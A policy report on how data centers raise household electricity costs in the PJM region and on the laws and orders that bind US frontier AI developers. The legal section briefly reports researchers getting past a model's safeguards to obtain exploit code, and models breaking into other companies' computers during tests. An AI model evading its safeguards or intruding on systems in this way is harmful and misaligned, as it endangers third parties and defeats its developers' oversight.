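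The New Mexico Public Regulation Commission's *Large Load Policy & Technical Analysis Survey* (2026) reports that when a data center closes early or never opens, regulators usually let the utility record the stranded cost and perhaps recover it through future rates, sometimes after reviewing whether the investment was prudent.

Forecasts of data center demand are uncertain enough to make this a serious risk. In July, PJM was about 6,800 megawatts short of the capacity it wanted for 2028–29. By early November, utilities had cut their forecasts for large loads so much that analysts at the investment bank Jefferies thought PJM might need to buy as little as 630 megawatts, as Howland reported in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (2026). Some of the missing demand may only be delayed. But if utilities had already built for the higher forecast, they would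 have had several thousand megawatts more capacity than their customers needed. The Regulatory Assistance Project says much of the country had this problem in the 1980s, when forecasts of rapid growth proved wrong.

It can also be hard to establish which customer a plant is for. Entergy Louisiana says its deals with Meta for the Richland Parish campus will save customers nearly $3 billion over 20 years. Entergy also wants to buy an aging gas plant in Texas. A consultant to the state's Public Service Commission said this plant would mainly serve Meta's campus and raise other customers' rates, Latitude Media reported. Entergy and Meta replied that the plant was meant to meet general growth in demand. If the consultant is right but the commission accepts the companies' account, Meta could honor its contract in full while other customers paid for much of the plant.

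### How data centers raise market prices

PJM pays power plants to be available when demand peaks, separately from paying for the energy they produce. It normally sets the price of this capacity about three years ahead, in an auction to buy enough for the region's forecast demand, including demand from data centers not yet built.

The capacity price rose more than ninefold in one year, according to PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). The last column shows the cost to a household responsible for 2 kilowatts of peak demand.

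| Year beginning June 1 | Capacity price per megawatt-day | Household's yearly share |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $28.92 | $21 |
| 2025 | $269.92 | $197 |
| 2026 | $329.17 | $240 |
| 2027 | $333.44 | $243 |
| 2028 | $325.00 | $237 |

Two kilowatts is 0.002 megawatts, so the household's share in the second row is 0.002 × $269.92 × 365, or about $197. The actual effect on a bill depends on how the household's utility buys power. In the Chicago area, the default supply rate rose by about 3 cents per kilowatt-hour in June 2025, which the local utility, ComEd, attributed primarily to the capacity auction. The Regulatory Assistance Project estimates that the increase costs most households an extra $100 to $200 a year, which is consistent with the $176 rise in the household's share in the table.

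A data center can pay all its own bills and still cause an increase like this, because other customers pay the higher price too. For example, if a region has 100,000 megawatts of demand and a capacity price of $50 per megawatt-day, customers pay $5 million a day. New data centers then add 5,000 megawatts of demand, and the owners of the extra plants needed to meet it will not run them for less than $150 per megawatt-day. Everyone now pays that price, so the data centers pay $750,000 a day and the other customers pay $15 million. The other customers' extra $10 million a day goes to the owners of plants that already existed.

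High prices are supposed to solve this problem by attracting new plants, but so far they have attracted few. PJM's latest auction secured about 525 megawatts from new and expanded plants, down from 774 in the previous auction. Investors are wary because nobody knows how much data center demand will arrive and because PJM keeps considering changes to its market, according to the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026). A cap has limited prices in the last three auctions, but PJM warns that a cap can also reduce investment. The cap may therefore be keeping household bills lower now while prolonging the shortage.

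The pledge's commitment to add new power supply is the right remedy in principle. If the companies in the example had opened 5,000 megawatts of new plants along with their data centers, the price could have stayed at $50. But the pledge has no deadline, and if a plant opens two years after the data center, other customers pay higher prices for those two years.

Joseph Bowring, whose firm Monitoring Analytics is PJM's independent market monitor, said the companies cannot keep the pledge under PJM's current rules, according to Utility Dive's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026). He wants data centers to contract for their own generation or, if they cannot, to buy capacity in a separate auction with 15-year contracts. Data centers alone would then pay the high price of new plants. His claim may be slightly too strong, since a company that brought enough new supply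 on time could offset the effect of its own demand. But few companies could have done so, because the whole region had only 525 megawatts of new capacity.

### What the price increase costs other customers

Data centers accounted for $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion in capacity charges from the July auction, according to Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026). The firm puts their effect over the last four auctions at $29.4 billion, or 46% of all capacity charges.

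Data centers pay for capacity too, so these figures are larger than the amount they have shifted to other people. The forecast behind the July auction included about 21,500 megawatts of data center demand. At $325 per megawatt-day, those data centers would pay roughly $2.5 billion a year, leaving about $3.8 billion for everyone else. Spread over the rest of the capacity in the auction, that comes to about $65 a year for the household in the table. This rough estimate assumes that all the data centers open and pay the auction price. If they don't open, other customers could owe more.

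Households can pay higher prices because of a data center that never uses any power, and that risk is large. Utility Dive reported that in the previous auction, about $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion that the monitor attributed to data centers came from ones not yet built.

By the monitor's figures, data centers account for a little over half of the increase in capacity costs. The last four auctions cost $63.6 billion, whereas four years at the 2024–25 level would have cost about $9 billion. The monitor attributes $29.4 billion of the total to data centers. Abe Silverman, a research scholar at Johns Hopkins University, told Latitude Media that the capacity increases were almost entirely due to data centers, which is a stronger claim than these figures support. The Regulatory Assistance Project points to other causes, namely slow permits, long waits to connect new plants, and PJM's hurried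 changes to its rules, including those that set how much capacity each type of plant is credited with.

Capacity is also only part of the price of power. In the first half of 2026, the total wholesale cost of power in PJM was $114.50 per megawatt-hour, about 50% higher than a year before. The monitor attributes $11.11 of that to data centers' effect on capacity charges. Most of the increase came from energy itself, whose price nearly tripled from December to January. New data centers cannot explain such a sudden jump, though they may have raised energy prices somewhat. Utility Dive (2026), reporting on the figures through July, noted that the monitor's estimate leaves out any effect on energy or transmission costs.

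### Anthropic's promise to cover price effects

Anthropic's *Covering electricity price increases* details the company's February promise on market prices. Until new power generation is running to match its demand, Anthropic will work with utilities and outside experts to estimate how much that demand raises prices, and will cover the increase. It will also pay for all the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centers, including the shares that consumers would otherwise pay.

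This is the only one of these company promises that directly addresses the problem in PJM, and it could be expensive. Rough figures for the July auction suggest that data centers would pay $2.5 billion for their own capacity and raise other customers' costs by $3.8 billion. A company that also covered the full increase it caused in other customers' costs would pay about two and a half times its ordinary capacity bill.

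Compensating households for the price increase would also be difficult. The price depends on everyone's demand, so experts would have to decide how much of the increase to attribute to one company. Anthropic would then need a way to get the money to millions of households served by many utilities. The question of leased data centers is also unsettled, which is a significant gap because Anthropic rents computing power from other companies.

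### Studies of data centers and household bills

A February study by the consulting firm Charles River Associates for the Edison Electric Institute, the utilities' trade group, found that average residential rates nationwide had roughly kept pace with inflation over the previous five years. Increases were below average in 34 of 48 states. According to Power Magazine, the study attributed the largest increases to wildfire spending in California and volatile wholesale markets in the Northeast.

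The trade group has an interest in this result because its members earn money by building plants and lines for growing demand. A five-year average can also hide a recent change, and Draves reports that electricity prices rose 7.1% in 2025, more than twice the rate of inflation. Rates that kept pace with inflation might have fallen without data centers. Still, the study is useful evidence that data centers don't explain every high electric bill in the country.

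The study made an exception for PJM, a finding that is more credible because it was less convenient for the sponsor. Residential rates rose 18.4% in Maryland and 17.5% in Pennsylvania in the year to October 2025, the largest increases in the country. Most utilities in these states own no power plants and pass capacity costs on to customers. Customers of utilities that own their plants, such as Dominion Energy, saw only minor effects, even though the capacity price in Dominion's part of PJM rose by 798%, because getting power from their own utility's plants gives them some protection from the market price.

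The Regulatory Assistance Project reached a similar conclusion by looking at how capacity prices enter household rates. It found strong evidence that data centers were raising household costs in the parts of PJM where utilities buy power on the market, but it did not try to measure the effect nationally. It also warned against blaming markets, because customers of utilities that own their plants risk paying for plants nobody needs.

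The R Street Institute's preferred solution, letting business customers choose their suppliers instead of relying on a monopoly utility, would only partly protect other customers. The institute argues that data centers' costs and risks would then stay between them and their suppliers. That would help with a plant built for one data center, since the owner rather than the utility's customers would lose money if the data center closed. But Maryland and Pennsylvania already allow such choice, and it did not protect their households from higher capacity prices. A private contract for power from an existing plant still leaves less capacity for everyone else.

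ICF forecasts that residential rates will rise by 15% to 40% by 2030, or about 3% to 7% a year over five years. The low end is close to ordinary inflation, while the high end would be like repeating 2025's increase every year. The forecast includes rate increases from all causes, not just data centers, and it depends heavily on how many data centers open. ICF, like Charles River Associates, sells advice to the energy industry.

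The studies conflict less than their headlines suggest. Data centers have raised household bills substantially in parts of PJM, but the evidence for such an effect in most of the country is weak so far. That could change as utilities start charging for the plants they are now building.

### How a tariff makes the promise enforceable

A large-load tariff requires companies to pay as a condition of getting power, whether or not they signed the pledge. The New Mexico commission's survey called these tariffs the most potent tool now available for protecting ratepayers from failed projects.

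The most complete count is from November 2025, when a database listed 66 large-load tariffs and service rules across 34 states and 51 utilities, according to Power Magazine. Regulators had approved 36 of them. In July 2026, Latitude Media reported that 25 utilities had adopted or proposed tariffs for hyperscalers. The lower number probably reflects a narrower definition rather than a decline, since utilities were still filing new tariffs.

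The New Mexico survey describes an especially detailed set of terms from a 2025 Maryland bill that would have required utilities to file tariffs for data centers. The bill died in committee, but according to the survey, its terms closely resemble those of the most comprehensive tariffs that commissions have approved.

| Term | Requirement in the Maryland bill |
|---|---|
| Length of contract | A startup period of up to four years, plus at least 20 years |
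| Minimum payment | Monthly charges on at least 90% of the contracted capacity |
| Leaving after year 10 | A fee equal to 120 months of minimum charges |
| Collateral | Half of the minimum charges for the full term |
| Cancellation, or a delay of over 12 months | Repayment of what the utility spent on construction |

In a hypothetical case, a data center contracts for 200 megawatts, and the utility charges $5,000 per megawatt each month for use of the grid. After the startup period, the data center must pay for at least 180 megawatts, or $900,000 a month, even if it uses only 80. If it leaves after year 10, it owes another $108 million. The collateral would also be at least $108 million, because half of 20 years' minimum charges is 10 years' worth.

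These terms would have made most of the pledge's promise on unused power enforceable, but with two gaps. First, the bill let regulators waive the collateral for companies with strong credit and plenty of cash, so the richest hyperscalers could probably have avoided it. That is reasonable, since collateral matters most when a customer might go bankrupt. Second, if a line takes 40 years to pay off and the contract ends after 24, other customers still bear the risk for the last 16.

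The Maryland terms also applied to transmission and distribution charges, so they would not have affected the capacity price set in PJM's auction. A data center could have met all the terms in the table and still raised its neighbors' bills by pushing up that price.

The R Street Institute adds that a tariff cannot remove all of a utility's financial risk. If a data center deal goes wrong, the utility's parent company may have its credit rating downgraded and pay more to borrow, and customers may then pay higher rates. This seems right, although a tariff that requires collateral makes this outcome less likely than an informal agreement would.

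### What company contracts guarantee

Amazon's agreement with the Indiana utility NIPSCO is projected to save $1 billion over 15 years, or roughly $67 million a year. Amazon says its utility agreements in Indiana and several other states include minimum charges, financial guarantees and multiyear commitments.

NIPSCO can enforce the payments Amazon owes under the contract. The projected savings, $1 billion compared with what bills would otherwise have been, are an unenforceable forecast that depends on future costs, electricity demand and what regulators allow.

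Such savings can be small compared with a utility's other costs. In Michigan, DTE Energy forecast that its contract with Google would bring $1.7 billion in benefits over 20 years, an average of $85 million a year. DTE has also asked for a rate increase of $500 million this year. It promised not to request another until at least 2028, but only if Google and Oracle get their data centers running. Georgia Power made a firmer commitment in July 2025, when it froze its rates through 2028. It attributed the freeze to revenue from data centers and manufacturers. It had raised rates six times in about the previous three years.

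Utilities across the country had requested $18.6 billion in rate increases by late July, according to Latitude Media. Utilities also have to pay for fuel, storm protection and old equipment, so data center contracts could still be saving money. But a household that hears about billions in savings and then gets a higher bill will understandably doubt them.

Other companies' promises vary by site. Microsoft supports a proposed Wisconsin tariff that would charge very large customers the full cost of serving them. OpenAI promised in January that its data centers would not raise local electricity prices. Its partners are paying for dedicated solar power and batteries in Wisconsin, but in Michigan they plan to use DTE's existing power supply and add batteries. DTE says this protects other customers. Batteries help at peak times but do not generate power, so the Michigan plan fits the pledge's promise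 of new supply less well than the Wisconsin plan does.

### PJM's backstop auction

PJM's main attempt to charge large loads for the capacity shortage is a one-time purchase from new power plants, which it calls a reliability backstop. The White House and the governors of all 13 PJM states endorsed the idea in January 2026. PJM would sign contracts of up to 15 years, so investors could count on being paid even if data center growth slowed.

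PJM had planned to start taking offers on September 30. The day before, FERC suspended the plan for five months, mainly over how to divide the cost, so PJM will not hold the auction in 2026. PJM says that FERC "largely accepted" its proposal, while *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’* (Howland, 2026) describes the approval as only partial.

PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (2026) describes an amended plan that would open bidding on March 1, 2027, and announce results on May 10. PJM would divide the cost among areas according to how much large-load demand in each is forecast to grow from summer 2026 to 2028–29. An area with no new data centers would pay little or nothing, which is a clear improvement on the ordinary auction.

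However, PJM would bill the companies that supply power to customers, not the data centers themselves. If a utility in Ohio owed $100 million because of three new data centers, state regulators would still have to make sure it charged those three and not its other customers. The plan also leaves the ordinary capacity auction in place, so existing plants would continue to earn the high price that everyone pays.

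The cost of PJM's purchase has become much less certain. PJM would pay an average of up to $555 per megawatt-day. At that price, 6,800 megawatts would cost about $1.4 billion a year, and the 630 megawatts that Jefferies thought possible would cost about $130 million. A smaller purchase would reduce the risk of paying for 15 years for plants that aren't needed. But it might not lower household bills, because even a shortage of 630 megawatts could keep the ordinary capacity price close to its cap.

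### Federal rules for connecting large loads

FERC is also reconsidering how large loads connect to the grid. On June 18, it ordered the six regional grid operators it regulates to justify or reform their rules for data centers and other large customers. The orders did not themselves change any tariff, as Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* explains.

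In its order to PJM, FERC raised the concern that large loads could shift grid costs to other transmission customers. It wanted a standard cost recovery agreement that would make large loads bear the costs and risks of the upgrades they need, according to Akin Gump's *FERC Directs PJM Interconnection to Revise Tariff to Expedite Data Center Development* (2026). Existing agreements of this kind can include guaranteed revenue, payments for any shortfall and termination fees. Orrick's *FERC Show Cause Orders Signal Broad Reform to Large Load Interconnection Policies* (2026) reports that FERC Commissioner Judy Chang warned that individually negotiated deals might not protect customers well enough. A standard agreement would help because a utility eager to attract a data center has a reason to offer it easy terms.

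In October, the Energy Department asked for continuous tracking of whether projects open, shrink, fall behind or get canceled, which the pledge does not provide. In a rare filing at FERC, it argued that this would help assign the cost of new generation to the customers responsible, according to Howland's *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* (2026). Tracking would be particularly useful in PJM, where households pay for forecast demand.

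That same month, FERC rejected most of PJM's plan to cut power to large loads that had not brought matching new generation. FERC said the plan intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory, as Howland reported in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* (2026). The legal objection may well be sound, but the decision removed a strong incentive to keep the pledge, because companies that might lose power on the hottest day of the year would have had good reason to bring their own supply on time.

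The grid operators have since filed new proposals, which Howland's *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (2026) describes. PJM wants to study requests from large loads and new power plants together in a one-year review. Other operators focused on flexible demand, rules for customers who bring their own capacity, and clearer costs. A joint review could shorten the gap between a data center's opening and its power plant's, when other customers are most exposed to higher prices.

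FERC has said that states are still responsible for preventing cost shifting among retail customers. A data center in Ohio and one in Illinois could therefore sign the same federal agreement and leave their neighbors with quite different electricity bills.

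## What already binds frontier AI developers in the United States

As Ansari and other supporters of legislation point out, no federal statute requires a company to test a frontier model for dangerous abilities or to get permission before releasing one. But the government can stop a release, and developers do have some legal duties. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law to force Anthropic to withdraw two models within hours. Since January, California has been able to seek penalties from the largest developers for breaking their own safety rules.

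### The June executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, after Anthropic announced in April that its Mythos model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to write classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models." Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government early access to a covered model and help choose the "trusted partners" who would get it next.

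The government's access can start up to 30 days before the release to those partners, which may come well before the public release. If a company plans to give a model to banks and utilities on September 1 and to everyone else on September 15, the government could start testing on August 2, more than six weeks before the public release.

The order covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was poor at finding software flaws would not qualify. In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Congressional Research Service noted an apparent shift away from the broader safety concerns of President Biden's 2023 order, which Trump rescinded. It also warned that the voluntary design would leave gaps if major developers declined to take part or if 30 days was too short to find the risks.

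Trump's order states that "nothing in this section" authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. This disclaimer does not affect whatever powers agencies have under other laws. A separate clause denies everyone the right to enforce the order in court, so a company could not sue the government for ignoring the disclaimer. As Just Security pointed out, the administration could not lawfully have created a mandatory system by executive order without a statute authorizing it.

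### How the Commerce Department withdrew two models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They share one underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while only a small group of cybersecurity partners could use Mythos. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

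The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that David Sacks described the result as enabling a "cyber weapon" and said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or pull the model. Anthropic considered the bypass minor. It reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models had found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit.

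Anthropic was judging its own product, but its account includes test results. The government's letter gave no details of the security concern. If the results are right, the bypass gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere, including from Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that an American export order could not withdraw. The government could still reasonably have worried that a method that exposed minor flaws in one test might expose worse ones in another.

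The legal basis was also doubtful. Export law restricts sending sensitive technology abroad, and it also covers some disclosures inside the country. If an American company shows controlled source code to a French engineer in Chicago, the law can treat that as an export to France. Commerce can also require a single company to get a license by sending it a letter, without a public rulemaking. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but Rozenshtein writes that nobody had previously used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

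Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* found two main problems with the letter. Commerce cited a rule on military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but restricted all foreign nationals. The law also requires a "release" of technology, and a person who types a question into Fable sees only the answer, not the model's weights (the numbers that make it work). Rozenshtein thought the government's position plausible, since an answer that helped someone build a hacking tool might count as controlled technology. But the letter restricted the models, not particular answers. Rozenshtein also noted that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if existing law clearly covered it.

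None of this helped Anthropic on June 12. Willful violations of export law can carry up to 20 years in prison, so a company that receives such a letter has good reason to comply at once and contest it later. A legal technology company sued over the order on June 23, but the government lifted the controls a week later and can now argue that nothing is left for a court to decide.

Anthropic restored access on July 1, after 19 days. It had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also refused harmless programming requests more often. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that included conditions Anthropic had accepted. The company agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick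 added that Commerce could reimpose the controls if Anthropic failed to meet its commitments.

Those conditions apply to one company and depend on a threat that a court might not uphold. They are still harder to ignore than a voluntary promise, because Anthropic has already seen the government carry out the threat.

### The request to OpenAI

While Anthropic's models were still under restriction, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. On June 26, OpenAI gave the model to about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved the companies, while OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026)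 states only that their participation was "shared with the government."

OpenAI complied with the request but argued that this kind of process keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including those who defend computer networks, and should not become "the long-term default." The public release came on July 9, after what OpenAI called a green light from the government. Fortune (2026) reported that chief executive Sam Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with officials including Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and said OpenAI had made many changes during the talks.

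No law required the 13-day delay. OpenAI may have agreed partly because it wanted a good relationship with the government and a say in the framework officials were writing. It had also just seen a competitor lose its two best models overnight, and its lawyers probably took that into account.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

In an October Lawfare analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, Conner (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. Conner works on technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, and made the argument at greater length in its *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Conner argues that the government decides what standards a powerful model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. Conner also argues that if the government punishes companies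 that refuse its requests, a program is voluntary in name only, and that the export order showed OpenAI and everyone else what might happen if they refused.

The charge comes from the right as well as from the administration's opponents. In June 2026, *What Should Be Done*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, called the supposedly voluntary program a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime."

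Conner is persuasive about the pressure on companies, but "licensing" makes the arrangement sound more orderly than it is. License applicants normally know what they must prove, but here the government has published no criteria. Congress has also set no safety standard, so officials could let a dangerous model through or hold back a safe one without breaking any rule about AI safety.

Companies also have no settled route of appeal. Congress exempted most export control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute companies usually rely on to challenge a federal agency in court. A company can ask Commerce to reconsider, or sue on the ground that officials exceeded their legal powers or violated the Constitution. But a lawsuit can easily last longer than the few months in which a new model is ahead of its competitors. A company that agreed to an informal request would have even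 less to appeal.

A licensing system would check every model above some threshold. The government's current power is closer to an occasional veto, because a developer can release its model untested if nobody asks it to wait. The public therefore gets less protection than it would under licensing, and companies face more uncertainty.

Conner worries most that a president could abuse the power to restrict models, by letting a favored company release its model while holding up a competitor's, or by giving only one political party early access. These cases are hypothetical, but the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over the Pentagon's attempt to label the company a "supply chain risk," which makes the suspicion of favoritism hard to dismiss. Conner concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to give the president temporary power to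 restrict models, subject to mandatory disclosure and judicial review. Anthropic likewise wants any such power to rest on a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts."

### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the voluntary framework in August but still had not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested it under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and then sued (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In September, the group narrowed its request to the framework's text, the terms for companies joining a related cybersecurity clearinghouse, the identity of the trusted partners and the legal authority for the arrangement.

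On October 30 the government withheld all 30 records, totaling 60 pages, that it had found on its AI pre-release review framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). One was a seven-page document dated July 31 and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models." The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government refused despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September.

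The government cited exemptions for classified information, material that another statute protects and privileged internal documents. It has a good case for keeping the hacking tests secret, since an attacker could learn from them and a developer could train a model to pass them. The case for withholding the procedure is much weaker, because officials could publish how long a review lasts, who makes the decision and how a company can contest it without helping an attacker. The exemption for internal documents is also a poor basis for withholding the procedure, because courts have long held that it does not let an agency keep secret the rules it has adopted.

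### California's three laws

SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. Nolan (2025), in *California governor signs landmark AI safety law*, described its central requirement as public disclosure of safety protocols by major AI companies. The heaviest duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must:

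- publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and follow it
- publish a report on those assessments when they release a new frontier model
- send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally

All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. According to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025), the law also protects employees who warn about serious risks and lets the state attorney general seek civil penalties. These penalties apply only to the larger companies and can reach $1 million per violation.

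The duty to follow the published framework makes otherwise voluntary commitments legally binding. If a company promises in its framework to get outside testing of any model that can help design a biological weapon, then releases such a model without the tests, the attorney general could sue. But the company writes the framework and can weaken it, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. A $1 million penalty is only 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company that could owe it.

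The incident rules have a gap that became clear in 2026, when several models broke into other companies' computers during tests. The law's definition of a critical incident covers a loss of control that causes death or injury, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. A break-in during a test may well fall outside that definition if nobody is hurt.

SB 53 does not let California block an AI model's release. Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, objecting that it applied stringent standards based on a model's size without sufficiently considering where people used it.

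On September 9, 2026, Newsom signed two laws on outside checks of AI systems. One of them, SB 813, takes effect on January 1, 2027, and sets up independent organizations to assess models. The California State Senate calls the framework voluntary, so developers don't have to seek an assessment. In a mid-2026 analysis, the California State Assembly described these organizations as "super-auditors" that could judge whether a model went beyond the legal minimum.

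AB 1405 regulates the auditors. The state must set up a registry by January 1, 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may conduct covered audits, which assess the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both bills, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed them because national and international auditing standards were still developing. The trade group has a point about timing, but auditors need some rules before anyone can rely on their work, and the audits in the FRONTIER Act would be of little use if a developer could hire the most lenient auditor.

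### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53. Like SB 53, it applies mainly to developers with over $500 million in revenue and requires them to publish and follow a safety framework. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, instead of California's usual 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the companies.

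The legislature's original bill would have barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Hochul's changes removed that ban. Neither state therefore sets a level of danger above which a company may not release a model. Such a limit is the main thing federal safety legislation could add.

### Federal attempts to displace state law

A federal statute can preempt, or displace, state laws on the same subject. Congress came closest to preempting state AI laws in 2025, when the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year freeze on enforcing many of them. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze.

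Trump then tried to discourage state AI laws with an executive order on December 11, 2025. The order directed White House advisers to seek federal legislation that would preempt them, according to Morrison Foerster (2025). It also set up a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that kept them. The order cannot itself repeal a state law. The task force would have to persuade a judge that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal law, and SB 53 seems fairly hard to challenge because it treats Californian and out-of-state developers alike.

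Congress has not passed the legislation Trump asked for, either as outlined in the March blueprint or in the narrower FRONTIER Act, so developers must still comply with SB 53. California has meanwhile kept legislating. *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), by WilmerHale, a law firm that advises technology companies, described growing tension between the state and Washington as Newsom worked through another round of bills in late September.

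### Duties from Europe

American developers that offer their models in the European Union must also follow its AI Act. Since August 2, 2025, providers of new general-purpose models have had to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most capable models, which the law presumes to be those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, have further duties on testing, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity. For models on the market before August 2, 2025, providers have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

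Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $10 billion in revenue could owe about $300 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation in California. The Commission relied on the Act's cybersecurity duties when it responded to Mythos in the spring, according to the newsletter techieray.

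### What existing law can and cannot do

In 2023 Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said there was "no AI exemption to the laws on the books." Someone who takes that view could argue that enforcement matters more than new legislation. If a company falsely advertised that it tested every model to see whether it could help with biological weapons, the FTC could treat the claim as deceptive. Many state attorneys general have similar powers. People injured by an AI product can also sue its maker. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a product liability case over a teenager's death to proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI.

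Consumer law is useful here and needs no vote in Congress. But a company that never mentions its safety testing cannot deceive people about it, so consumer law alone gives companies a reason to stay silent. SB 53 closes that gap for large developers by requiring them to publish a safety framework.

Liability law mostly applies after someone has been harmed, and the harm can be hard to trace to a developer. If criminals used a model to shut down a hospital's computers, patients would have to show that the developer was careless and that the attack would have failed without its model, though the criminals might have succeeded with another one. The threat of a lawsuit also deters less in the worst cases. A company worth $200 billion that caused a $1 trillion disaster could pay for at most a fifth of the damage, so it has too little financial reason to prevent such a disaster.

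Trump's June order tells the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. The main federal hacking statute generally requires intentional access, so it fits someone who deliberately uses a chatbot to hack much better than a developer whose model got out of a badly configured test.

Competition law could get in the way of safety. Regulators can use it against a company that shuts out its competitors, but it also restricts agreements between competitors. If the leading developers agreed to wait 60 days before using each new model for research, a court might treat the agreement as a conspiracy to hold back their products. This partly answers Sacks's question about why companies need permission to slow down. Each company may slow down on its own, but a joint delay is legally safer if a statute requires or permits it.

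### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Binding on developers? | Who enforces it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | No | Nobody directly | Early government access to models with advanced hacking abilities |
| Export controls | Yes, though their reach is disputed | Commerce Department | Foreign access to controlled technology |
| California SB 53 | Yes, since January 2026 | State attorney general | Safety frameworks, model reports, incidents and whistleblowers |
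| California SB 813 | No, voluntary from January 2027 | Government Operations Agency oversees the assessors | Independent assessment of models |
| California AB 1405 | No, it binds auditors by January 2029 | Government Operations Agency runs the registry | Who may audit compliance with state law |
| New York RAISE Act | Yes, from January 2027 | State attorney general | Safety frameworks and incident reports |
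| EU AI Act | Yes, for models offered in the EU | European Commission | Documentation, testing, incidents and cybersecurity |
| Consumer, liability and competition law | Yes | FTC, Justice Department, states and private plaintiffs | Deception, injuries and anticompetitive conduct |

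## Whether voluntary commitments are kept and how far the comparison holds

It is too early to judge most of the ratepayer pledge, because the power plants that companies promised will take years to build. But five of the seven companies that signed it in March 2026 (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had already made eight voluntary commitments on AI safety at the Biden administration's request in 2023.

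### The 2023 safety commitments

The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect model weights from theft and report publicly on what their models can do. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. The commitments were to last until regulations on the same subjects took effect. They remained in place after Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI.

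In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked what the 16 companies had done by the end of 2024. They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a program to detect insider threats, and looked for answers in the companies' public documents. Two of the researchers independently scored every company. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

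Scores averaged 53% and ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. The five companies that later signed the ratepayer pledge averaged 73%, which is mildly encouraging for the pledge.

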